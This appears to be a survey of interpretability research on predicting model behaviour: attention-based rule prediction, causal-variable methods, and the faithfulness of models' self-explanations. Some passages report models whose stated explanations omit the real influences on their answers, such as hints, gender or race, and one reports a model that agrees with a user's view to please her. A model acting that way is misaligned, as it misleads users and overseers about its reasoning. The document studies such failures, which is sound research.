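Researchers can count how often a kind of prediction fails by training many networks on the same task and making that kind of prediction about each one. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this with hundreds of small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They used each network's attention on familiar data, which resembles its training set, to predict its answers on unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, data.

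Earlier work also studied populations of trained networks. In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe their winning entry in a competition to predict how well trained networks generalise. The entry scored the quality of the networks' internal representations. Li and colleagues instead predict which rule a network has learned.

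### Two rules that fit the same training data

The networks read a string of parentheses and answer "true" or "false". Two rules fit the training data:

- Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Under the nesting rule, the closing parentheses must also never outnumber the opening ones at any point, reading from the left.

The string "())(" has two opening and two closing parentheses, so it is true under the counting rule. It is false under the nesting rule because the third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Li and colleagues kept all strings on which the two rules disagree out of the training data. Both rules therefore gave the correct label for every training example, so a network could reach perfect accuracy on them with either rule.

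If we knew which rule a network follows, we could predict how its output would change when its input is edited. For example, swapping the second and fourth symbols of "(())" produces "())(". A network that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets should still output "true", while one that checks nesting should switch to "false".

The 270 transformers had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small during training. For each of these 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five sets of random starting parameters and three orderings of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

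Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings for which the two rules disagree. Sixty-six networks answered "true" every time, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight answered "false" at least 90% of the time, as the other rule requires, though only three did so every time. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. That shortcut would fail on about half of the "false" training examples, so these networks must handle familiar strings in some other way, and testing on familiar strings would not have revealed the shortcut. Li and colleagues suspect that it is left over from an early stage of training.

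### Reading the rule from attention

Each network produces its answer at a special token at the end of the string, so Li and colleagues examined each head's attention from that token to every symbol. They call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to that point. In "())(", only the third position is a violation.

A head tracks violations on a string if some attention threshold separates the violations from all other positions, whichever group gets more attention. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. In the familiar data, every such string is a "false" example, because a properly nested string has no violations.

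Such heads should be informative, because a head needs the running balance of parentheses at each position to separate violations from other positions. A first-layer head receives only each symbol and its place in the string, and none of the 270 networks had a hierarchical head in its first layer. A hierarchical head in a later layer therefore suggests that the network has already computed the running balance, which the nesting rule requires at every position but the counting rule requires only at the end.

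The prediction is that a network with at least one hierarchical head on familiar data will follow the nesting rule, meaning it answers "false" to more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head followed the rule. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head. Wen and colleagues had already shown that a transformer can check nesting with uniform attention, so the absence of a hierarchical head is weaker evidence than its presence.

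A natural baseline is to predict only from how each network was trained. Li and colleagues compared three predictors on held-out networks. The table gives each predictor's AUROC for separating nesting networks from the others, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | 120 random networks held out | All networks with one depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical-head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 |
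| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On random networks, the training settings alone gave the best predictions. A third of the networks have one layer, and none of those follows the nesting rule, so depth alone is enough to predict many cases.

The fall to 0.54 in the last column is not very surprising, because the 30 held-out networks differ in only one training setting, width, which had no significant effect on the rule. Their depth and weight decay are the same. Attention still separated these networks fairly well. This result is more useful, because most of the differences between them come from random starting parameters and data order, which training settings can't predict.

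The five attention statistics measure properties such as how concentrated the attention is, and are not based on any theory of nesting. They were slightly more accurate than the hierarchical-head rule, so the accuracy doesn't depend on an interpretation that people can understand.

Correctly predicting which rule a network follows still leaves many of its answers uncertain. A network that answers "false" to 60% of the unfamiliar strings counts as following the nesting rule, but predictions based on that rule would be wrong for the other 40%.

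### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that follows the hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "does", to the front, while one that follows the linear rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't", and produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the familiar sentences, the main clause's auxiliary always comes first, so both rules give the same question.

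Here the predictive head is an attention head in the first three layers that gives more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 have such a head. About 76% of those 59 follow the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the models that follow the rule have such a head. These two percentages give an F1 score of 0.80.

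That F1 score of 0.80 is no better than a constant guess. The percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models follow the hierarchical rule, so predicting "hierarchical" for every model would give the same score. About 45 of the 59 models with the head follow the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it, so the head does carry some information. Its AUROC in cross-validation was 0.76.

The test for the head may be part of the problem. In the familiar sentences, the main auxiliary is also the first, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass. Lee and colleagues described the same ambiguity in a hypothetical neuron that could respond either to doctors or to men. The parentheses test partly avoids this ambiguity because the familiar strings contain violations, which a head has to detect.

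### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Hierarchical heads in the parentheses networks come in two main types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations than to other positions. Sign-matching heads do so only when the string ends on a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. Among networks with a hierarchical head on familiar data, 81% had only the sign-matching type.

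To test whether the networks use these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention equally over all the tokens it could read. Networks with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less closely, while those with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. The sign-matching heads therefore seem to suppress the rule, even though both types of head are associated with it.

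The unfamiliar strings all end with equal counts, so none ends on a violation, and sign-matching heads mostly attend to positions without violations. This might hide the evidence the network needs to answer "false". Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

This result sorts heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the prediction sorts them by their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less closely. The heads used for prediction are therefore not simply the ones that suppress the rule. In the question-forming models, ablating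 the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so those heads predict whether a model follows the rule but have little effect on whether it does.

Ablating these heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.24, though noise may have weakened it, since the effects on familiar strings were so small. A researcher who ablated the heads on familiar strings alone would probably have concluded that they hardly mattered.

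### Is prediction enough without a cause?

Li and colleagues argue that predicting a model's behaviour is worthwhile even without a causal account. They take the position, known in philosophy of science as instrumentalism, that a theory's job is to predict what we can observe, whether or not the things it describes are real. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had already used the parentheses task in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* to question the idea that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour.

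The paper's main analogy is genetics, where researchers can find correlations between traits, such as red hair and tolerance to painkillers, before anyone understands the mechanism. Targeted interventions can also mislead. Editing a gene with CRISPR can activate p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, so experimenters may unknowingly select cells in which p53 is defective. Ablating a component of a network could similarly disturb the network in unexpected ways, or have no effect because a backup component takes over.

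They add that several mechanisms can often explain the same ablation results, and that explanations often fail to carry over to new data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from a toy network, where a sparse autoencoder trained on activations for familiar data became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from that data.

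The case against relying on correlations is that finding and testing them requires many networks. Li and colleagues could check their rule against 180 networks because they had measured what each one did on unfamiliar strings. The developer of a large language model usually has only one and cannot train hundreds more. A correlation found in small networks might not hold for the large one, and without knowing why the correlation exists, the developer can't tell which differences between the networks would break it.

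Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They expect larger models to vary less from one random seed to another and to rely less on individual heads. They also knew in advance which two rules to look for. Even so, a third kind of behaviour appeared in the networks that relied on the first symbol, and a test for hierarchical heads could not have predicted it.

### Features that help produce the answer

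Researchers can test a causal method within a single network by comparing the network's answers to different prompts. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They predicted whether the model's answer to a prompt was correct.

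For each task, they started from an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed and found where the model stores one of its intermediate variables, by swapping activations between familiar prompts. They then used the variable in two ways:

1. Counterfactual simulation copies the variable's value from the new prompt into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. The score measures how consistently the outputs change as the algorithm says they should.
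2. Value probing trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value. The score is the probability that the classifier gives to the most likely value for the new prompt.

In one task, the model names the country a city is in, and the variable is that country. Suppose copying the variable's value from a prompt about one city into prompts about other cities makes the model name the first city's country. Then the model probably reached its answer to the first prompt in the usual way, so that answer is more likely to be correct.

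The other tasks were picking out the name that occurs only once in a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to hide any knowledge of Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues made two unfamiliar versions of each task by changing details that should not matter, such as the currency symbol. All the changes lowered the model's accuracy.

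They compared their methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own output) and with correctness probes, which learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the AUROC for five of the ten unfamiliar versions. They measured confidence in several ways, and the table includes only the best result.

| Unfamiliar version | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token |
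|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Names in Chinese | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| City questions after examples from Suriname | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompt | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. Its lead on the reworded Harry Potter prompt was smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it may be due to chance. The advantage was clearest where the change reduced the model's accuracy most. When the examples before a city question came from Vietnam, accuracy barely fell, and confidence and simulation predicted errors equally well, both scoring 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell much further, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.74 while simulation stayed at 0.93.

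The table doesn't show whether the causal variable is responsible, because simulation is also a different method from probing. A fairer test applies the same correctness probe to different activations. In six of the ten versions, the model stores the causal variable somewhere other than the last prompt token. In five of those six, a probe on the causal variable predicted better than probes on the last token and on unrelated background activations. In the sixth, which rephrased the name task, the probe on background activations predicted better, at 0.75 against 0.67.

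Activations that affect a model's output do not always predict whether that output will be correct. Swapping some activations in early layers strongly affected the output, but those activations predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the unfamiliar prompt and reading its answer. It estimates whether that answer is right, so it could warn a user about an unreliable response, but it couldn't predict how an edit to the input would change the answer before running the model on the edited input. Li and colleagues' test is stricter in this respect because their predictor examines a network's activations only on familiar data.

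### How both findings can hold

Li and colleagues compare networks, while Huang and colleagues compare prompts given to one network. Finding a hierarchical head can show that a network has learned to compute the running balance. But the head is there on every prompt, so we can't use its presence alone to tell which of that network's answers are right.

A feature can predict an output because it helps produce that output or because both depend on something else. Sign-matching heads plausibly predict the nesting rule for the second reason, since both depend on the running balance. Such a correlation lasts only as long as training keeps producing the two together. In Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model uses the variables to compute its answer, so an unusual prompt that disrupts the computation is likely to affect them too. That would explain why causal features usually predict better, even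 though a causal role is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction.

The weak correlation between ablation effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings is also compatible with this. Huang and colleagues check whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts still works on each new prompt, and treat a failure as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

The comparison also covered only a small selection of non-causal features, chosen mostly by their position in the network. It did not include patterns picked for their link to a particular rule, like the hierarchical heads, so it does not show that causal features outperform every non-causal one.

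### Comparing circuits in image classifiers

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, extended population studies to larger networks. They trained 48 image classifiers, using four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. Their main data set contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of each object. They trained each classifier on three of these styles and predicted how its accuracy on the fourth would compare with the other classifiers' accuracy.

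They extract a circuit for each class in each familiar style. The score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class in different styles, minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. For example, if the two "dog" circuits have a similarity of 0.8, the two "horse" circuits have a similarity of 0.7, and a dog circuit and a horse circuit have an average similarity of 0.3, the score is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

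This circuit score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unfamiliar style. The correlation was 0.73 for accuracy on held-out images in the familiar styles, which is much easier to measure. On two larger data sets, the circuit score's correlations were 0.82 and 0.79, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for familiar accuracy. The practical gain was smaller in one test of model selection, where the best classifier was among the top five by circuit score and the top seven by familiar accuracy.

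Banerjee and colleagues prove that their score recovers the true ranking as the number of styles grows, but the proof assumes the relationship in question, that more accurate classifiers have higher scores. Their evidence for this assumption is the correlation itself.

*Inside-Out* also uses circuits to predict how vision transformers will perform on unfamiliar images. Its two measures reached rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.98 in Banerjee and colleagues' main comparison, but both need unlabelled images in the unfamiliar style.

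Each of the 48 classifiers had a different combination of architecture, training method and regularisation. Ordinary training gave low circuit scores and low accuracy, while a method designed to find features that hold across styles gave high values of both. A prediction based only on these settings might therefore have done well, as it did in the parentheses experiment, where training settings alone reached an AUROC of 0.95. Training several copies of each classifier with different random seeds would show whether the circuits improve on that prediction.

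## Whether explanations help people and models predict outputs

The studies of trained networks made each prediction by applying a formula to measurements of the network. When an explanation is written in words, a person or language model has to interpret it, and may misunderstand it, rely on it too much or ignore it. Simulatability is how well that reader can predict the target model's outputs with the explanation's help.

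### From forward to counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017 to evaluate explanations by how well they help people predict a model's output. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether various kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. The task has two versions. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output for that input. In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an input, its output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an edited input.

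Forward simulation is flawed because the explanation can give away the answer. "She has diabetes because her glucose is high" reveals the model's output whether or not glucose affected it. Reading an explanation for every input is also tedious, as Chen, Zhong and colleagues pointed out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). An explanation is more useful if it also applies to inputs the reader hasn't seen. Counterfactual simulation directly tests whether it does.

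### Generality and precision

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because BLTs contain bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it led to the wrong prediction.

Chen and colleagues turned this kind of check into a procedure:

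1. A language model reads the explanation and writes new questions that it might settle (ten per explanation for yes/no questions).
2. People decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each new question. Questions with no implied answer drop out.
3. The target model answers the remaining questions.

Precision is how often the target model gives the answer an explanation implies, counting only the questions for which the explanation implies one. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

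Generality measures how varied those questions are, and equals one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. One of the similarity measures divides the number of words that two questions share by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words like "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of six words, so their similarity is 0.5. An explanation that determines the answers only to questions this similar has low generality, even if it is precise.

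Readers have to fill gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge. If a model's explanation states that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. A model that wrongly classifies pigs as herbivores would answer no, and the explanation would lose precision even though the answer was consistent with it. Chen and colleagues accept this because checking the model's background assumptions for every question would take too long.

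For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on tasks with two possible answers, which Chen and colleagues consider low. Precision was unrelated to plausibility, meaning how correct and coherent people found the explanations. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not help them predict its outputs.

But without a comparison predictor, we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to that figure. To check that their measure can detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that deliberately wrong explanations are worse than ordinary ones, but it doesn't show whether having an ordinary explanation helps at all.

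### Eighteen models explain themselves

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* makes that comparison on a large scale. The researchers collected explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models predicted heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, whether an employee would leave and whether a bank customer would open a deposit. They also chose between outcomes in self-driving-car dilemmas. Each of the seven data sets provided 1,000 pairs of an original and a counterfactual question. Five language models served as predictors.

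Explanations improved prediction accuracy for all 18 target models. Averaged over the predictors, the improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieved, ranged from 11% to 37%.

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models explained themselves better, with the normalized gain rising steadily from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest. But the highest gain overall came from a Gemma 3 model with only 4 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 had a gain of 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 28%.

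The normalized gain depended more on the subject of the question. It averaged 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30% on the dilemmas, which means the predictors did worse with its explanations than without them. In a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, the gains for two models were 9% and 3%.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the counterfactual answer wrong after reading it. The share of such explanations ranged from about 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15% for the smallest Qwen model among the ten models they list. The name is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right without the explanation, and some of these cases may just be hard to predict.

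On the income questions, edits to education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but edits to race, sex or age did not. Race and sex might have been expected to produce the most misleading explanations, since training discourages explanations that cite them. Individual explanations can still look misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed its answer for a Black, divorced woman with the same job, although the explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the edit changed both, we can't tell which of them the model responded to.

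### A moral dilemma with the genders swapped

In one of the dilemmas, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it continues ahead, it hits a concrete barrier and kills the four men inside: two doctors, an executive and one other. If it swerves, it kills four women with the same occupations, who are crossing on a red signal.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose for the car to continue ahead. GPT-5.2's explanation was that both options kill four people, and that the car should not deliberately steer into pedestrians when it could hit a barrier instead. Claude Opus 4.5's explanation also relied on a principle against actively causing harm, even to people who are breaking the law.

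The edit swaps the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Nothing in either explanation depends on gender, and swerving is still the active choice. A reader who relied on the explanations would predict that both models would continue ahead again, but both swerved.

The men die in both versions, so a rule of sparing the women would fit all four answers, while the stated principle fits only the first two. One pair of questions isn't enough to establish that the models follow such a rule. The researchers also collected only one answer to each question, so chance could have affected the results. Testing the rule properly would require more pairs and several answers to each question. The example shows why editing something the explanation leaves out can reveal more than editing something it mentions.

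The scoring method can penalize honest explanations. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice was arbitrary because the question forced it to make one. If that is true, its answer to the edited question is also arbitrary, so a predictor will often get it wrong, which lowers the explanation's score.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

The table shows the results of the paper's stricter control, in which the predictors read an explanation written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

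| Family of target model | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than the substitutes in every family, even when a stronger model wrote the substitute. But the substitutes produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned could have come from any competent model with the same answer.

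In one case that shows what the remainder can include, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than two years, and Sonnet's emphasized that her salary was low for her age and education. After an edit gave her more time at the company and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' new answers right when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

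The researchers attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge, meaning a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer lacks. Their control doesn't establish this, because the substitute explanation is another model's account of its own answer, written without knowing how the target model answered other questions. An observer who had studied a few hundred of the target's answers might explain the target better than it explains itself. The next section covers other evidence against privileged self-knowledge.

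### People gained confidence more than accuracy

The predictors in those experiments were language models, which may use explanations differently from people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave the same kind of task to 28 volunteers. They saw a yes/no question, the answer a "robot" (GPT-4) gave, and a follow-up question. They then guessed the robot's answer to the follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it.

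After the volunteers saw the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Over 700 follow-up questions, that is about 15 more correct guesses, which could easily be chance. If people changed 12% of their guesses between the two phases, the standard error of the rise would be at least 1.3 percentage points. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

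The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the follow-up question. When the follow-up only reworded the original question, they could already guess that the answer would stay the same. An explanation didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition it hadn't mentioned. Some explanations misled volunteers. After reading one that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, a volunteer dropped a correct first guess and concluded that the robot would call police officers' work dangerous.

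Explanations helped language models much more than people on the same task, raising accuracy by about 15 points for the stronger of two model judges and about 30 for the weaker. The comparison may not be fair, because the volunteers had to guess every time, while the judges first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer. Suppose a judge answers half the questions and gets 80% of those right, for an overall accuracy of 40%. If an explanation leads it to answer 90% of the questions and get 75% of those right, its overall accuracy rises to 67.5%, even though its guesses are slightly less accurate. The paper reports the judges' accuracy separately from how often they guessed, so some of their gain may have come from guessing more often.

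The judges' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found better agreement. On yes/no questions, GPT-4 agreed with their human readers almost as well as the readers agreed with one another. But those readers had passed an exam and followed a strict rule about what an explanation implies, so a language model may be a reasonable substitute for trained annotators but not for ordinary users.

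### Attribution scores put into words

Hong and Roth, who ran the study with volunteers, later compared attribution scores with explanations that models write. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about encyclopedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage, measured how the answer changed, and ranked the sentences or words by their effect. A template turned the ranking into English, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top-ranked one. GPT-5 mini then had to predict the model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage.

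| Explanation | Rise in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −1 to 1 |
| Most important sentence | 10 to 17 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten by a language model | 2 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | 3 to 4 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | 18 to 24 |

Single words carried too little context to help. Evidence rewritten in smoother English gave only a small gain, so fluency was no advantage here. Adding the second and third most important sentences raised the average gain from 14 to 17 points.

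The large gain for step-by-step reasoning is surprising because Chen and colleagues had found that it was not substantially better than explanations written after the answer. The two kinds were also about equally useful to the model judges in the study with volunteers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the Qwen models' reasoning traces were less useful than the explanations the models gave to users, possibly because the traces were five times as long.

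The examples in the paper suggest another possible reason for the difference. In one, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. The reasoning given to the predictor notes that the passage does not mention the Office of Eastern Medicine, so it appears to be an attempt to answer the follow-up question, although the design calls for reasoning about the original one. The second example has the same problem. Two examples can't show how common this was, but if the predictor was often given reasoning about the question whose answer it had to predict, the task was much easier than counterfactual simulation.

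Much of the gain also carried over between models. Llama 3's reasoning raised exact matches by 24 points when the predictor forecast Llama 3's own answers, and by an average of 18 points when it forecast the other two models' answers. As with the borrowed explanations, most of the information was about the passage and only some was about the model.

### Training models to be predictable

If explanations should help a reader predict a model's answers, developers can train for that directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did so with planted hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer:

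1. The target model answers a two-option question with the hint and again without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the first run and predicts the answer from the second.
3. If that prediction is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning to make the hint's influence explicit, with up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

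The training doesn't discourage the model from following hints. It only rewards reasoning that makes the effect of the hint predictable.

Hase and Potts score a predictor by the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detects and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly labels as uninfluenced. They do not use accuracy because it would depend on how many answers the hints change. A predictor that always predicts "no influence" scores 0. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training raised the score by 31 to 48 points across four data sets. On one of them, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms.

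In one example, a user asks whether eating her husband's last donut was morally unacceptable and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that the act would usually count as unacceptable, said it would adjust its response to match her view, and answered no. A reader of the second explanation can correctly predict that the model would answer yes if the user had not given her view.

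The results were much weaker for general follow-up questions, such as the same question about a different substance or with "most" changed to "least", where accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four data sets, this gain came from the answers rather than the reasoning. Training had made the model's answers more consistent, so the comparison predictor, who sees only the original answer, improved as well. On the other two, the reasoning's own contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. Accuracy did not improve on a fifth data set, which consisted of general-knowledge exam questions.

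What the model learned from hints carried over to hints not used in training, but hardly to hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. In an experiment with Qwen3-235B, the score for ordinary hints rose from 34% to 72%, while the score for hints against an answer rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between planted hints and general questions.

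### Why the gains differ so much

The table shows how much explanations raised accuracy in each setting, without any special training.

| Predictor | Edited question | Possible answers | Rise in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models | Record with one or two fields changed | Two | 4 to 11 |
| 28 people | Related yes/no question | Two | 2 |
| Stronger model judge | Related yes/no question | Two | 15 |
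| Weaker model judge | Related yes/no question | Two | 30 |
| GPT-5 mini, with step-by-step reasoning | Another question about the passage | Any text | 18 to 24 |
| Qwen3-235B, with step-by-step reasoning | Related question from two data sets | Two | 1.5 |

How much an explanation helps probably depends most on how the input is edited. Removing a planted hint changes one known thing, so the reasoning only needs to show whether the hint mattered. The answer to a question about a new substance may depend on facts that the model had no reason to mention. Hase and Potts suggest that explanations help more when a task exercises a skill than when it tests specific knowledge, and cite a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues, who extended counterfactual simulation to generation tasks. A rule for judging one case can apply to the next, but knowing a fact about one city usually doesn't help predict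 answers about another.

Stronger predictors also have less to gain from explanations because they can already work out more without them. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gained less than Qwen3-32B. The stronger predictors in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* were still more accurate with explanations than the weaker ones were, so their smaller gains do not mean that they used the explanations badly. A predictor stronger than all five might gain even less.

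The answer format affects how much an explanation can improve predictions. With two options, random guessing is right half the time, and predicting that the answer will stay the same often works well. With open-ended answers, the comparison predictor has to match the model's wording and guess when the model will decline to answer. An explanation can help with both by showing the model's habits, even if it contains no information about why the model gave a particular answer.

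### What a gain says about the network

A gain shows that the explanation gave the predictor new information about the model's answers to nearby questions, but the model may not have reached its answer in the way the explanation describes. Suppose a model predicts income from hours worked, but its explanation cites occupation. In real records, managers tend to work longer hours than clerks, so many pairs that differ in occupation also differ in hours. The explanation would then give the right prediction for many pairs and score well on a test based on real records. An edit that changed the occupation but not the hours would reveal the error. Taking pairs from real data keeps the edits plausible, but it also preserves the correlations that can make a false explanation look true.

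Like Integrated Gradients scores, the gain is also the same for two networks that give the same answers but compute them differently. None of these studies compared the explanations with activations or weights. The hint-trained models would show the same gain whether they learned to report an influence they detect in their own processing or learned which kinds of hint usually sway them.

An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict a model's outputs. Chen and colleagues note that a printout of a model's weights is a perfectly faithful account of what it computes, but nobody could predict an answer by reading it.

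## Whether activation-reading tools predict the effect of prompt edits

Some tools translate a model's activations into labelled concepts or plain English. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three such tools help an observer predict how editing a prompt changes a model's behaviour, and none did.

### Finding a behaviour and testing its cause

The test needed many behaviours whose response to edits was known. Karvonen and colleagues produced them with a procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

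1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes/no question that identifies it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and measures the behaviour rate after each edit.
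4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause, and weakly supported cases drop out.

One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

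Each experiment can be restated as a claim that the prompt edit changes the behaviour rate by at least 30 percentage points. The claim is labelled true if the rate changes by at least 50 points and false if it changes by at most 15. The table applies these thresholds to some of the randomNum experiments.

| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% | True |
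| Rename only min, to offset | 7% | True |
| Rename only max, to a | 17% | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 43% | Left out |
| Rename max and min to upper and lower | 57% | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The mistake seems to come from two names that together suggest a range. The agent tests only causes it considers plausible, so the false claims are not obviously false. Many people would probably have expected the explanatory comment to fix the mistake.

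### The three tools

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. The predictor picks a stretch of the transcript and can ask the oracle any question about the activations there.

A natural-language autoencoder uses two modified copies of the target model. The first turns an activation vector into a short English description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The predictor chooses up to 32 token positions at a time and gets a description for each.

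The sparse autoencoder returns the 15 most active features at each chosen position, with an English label for each feature.

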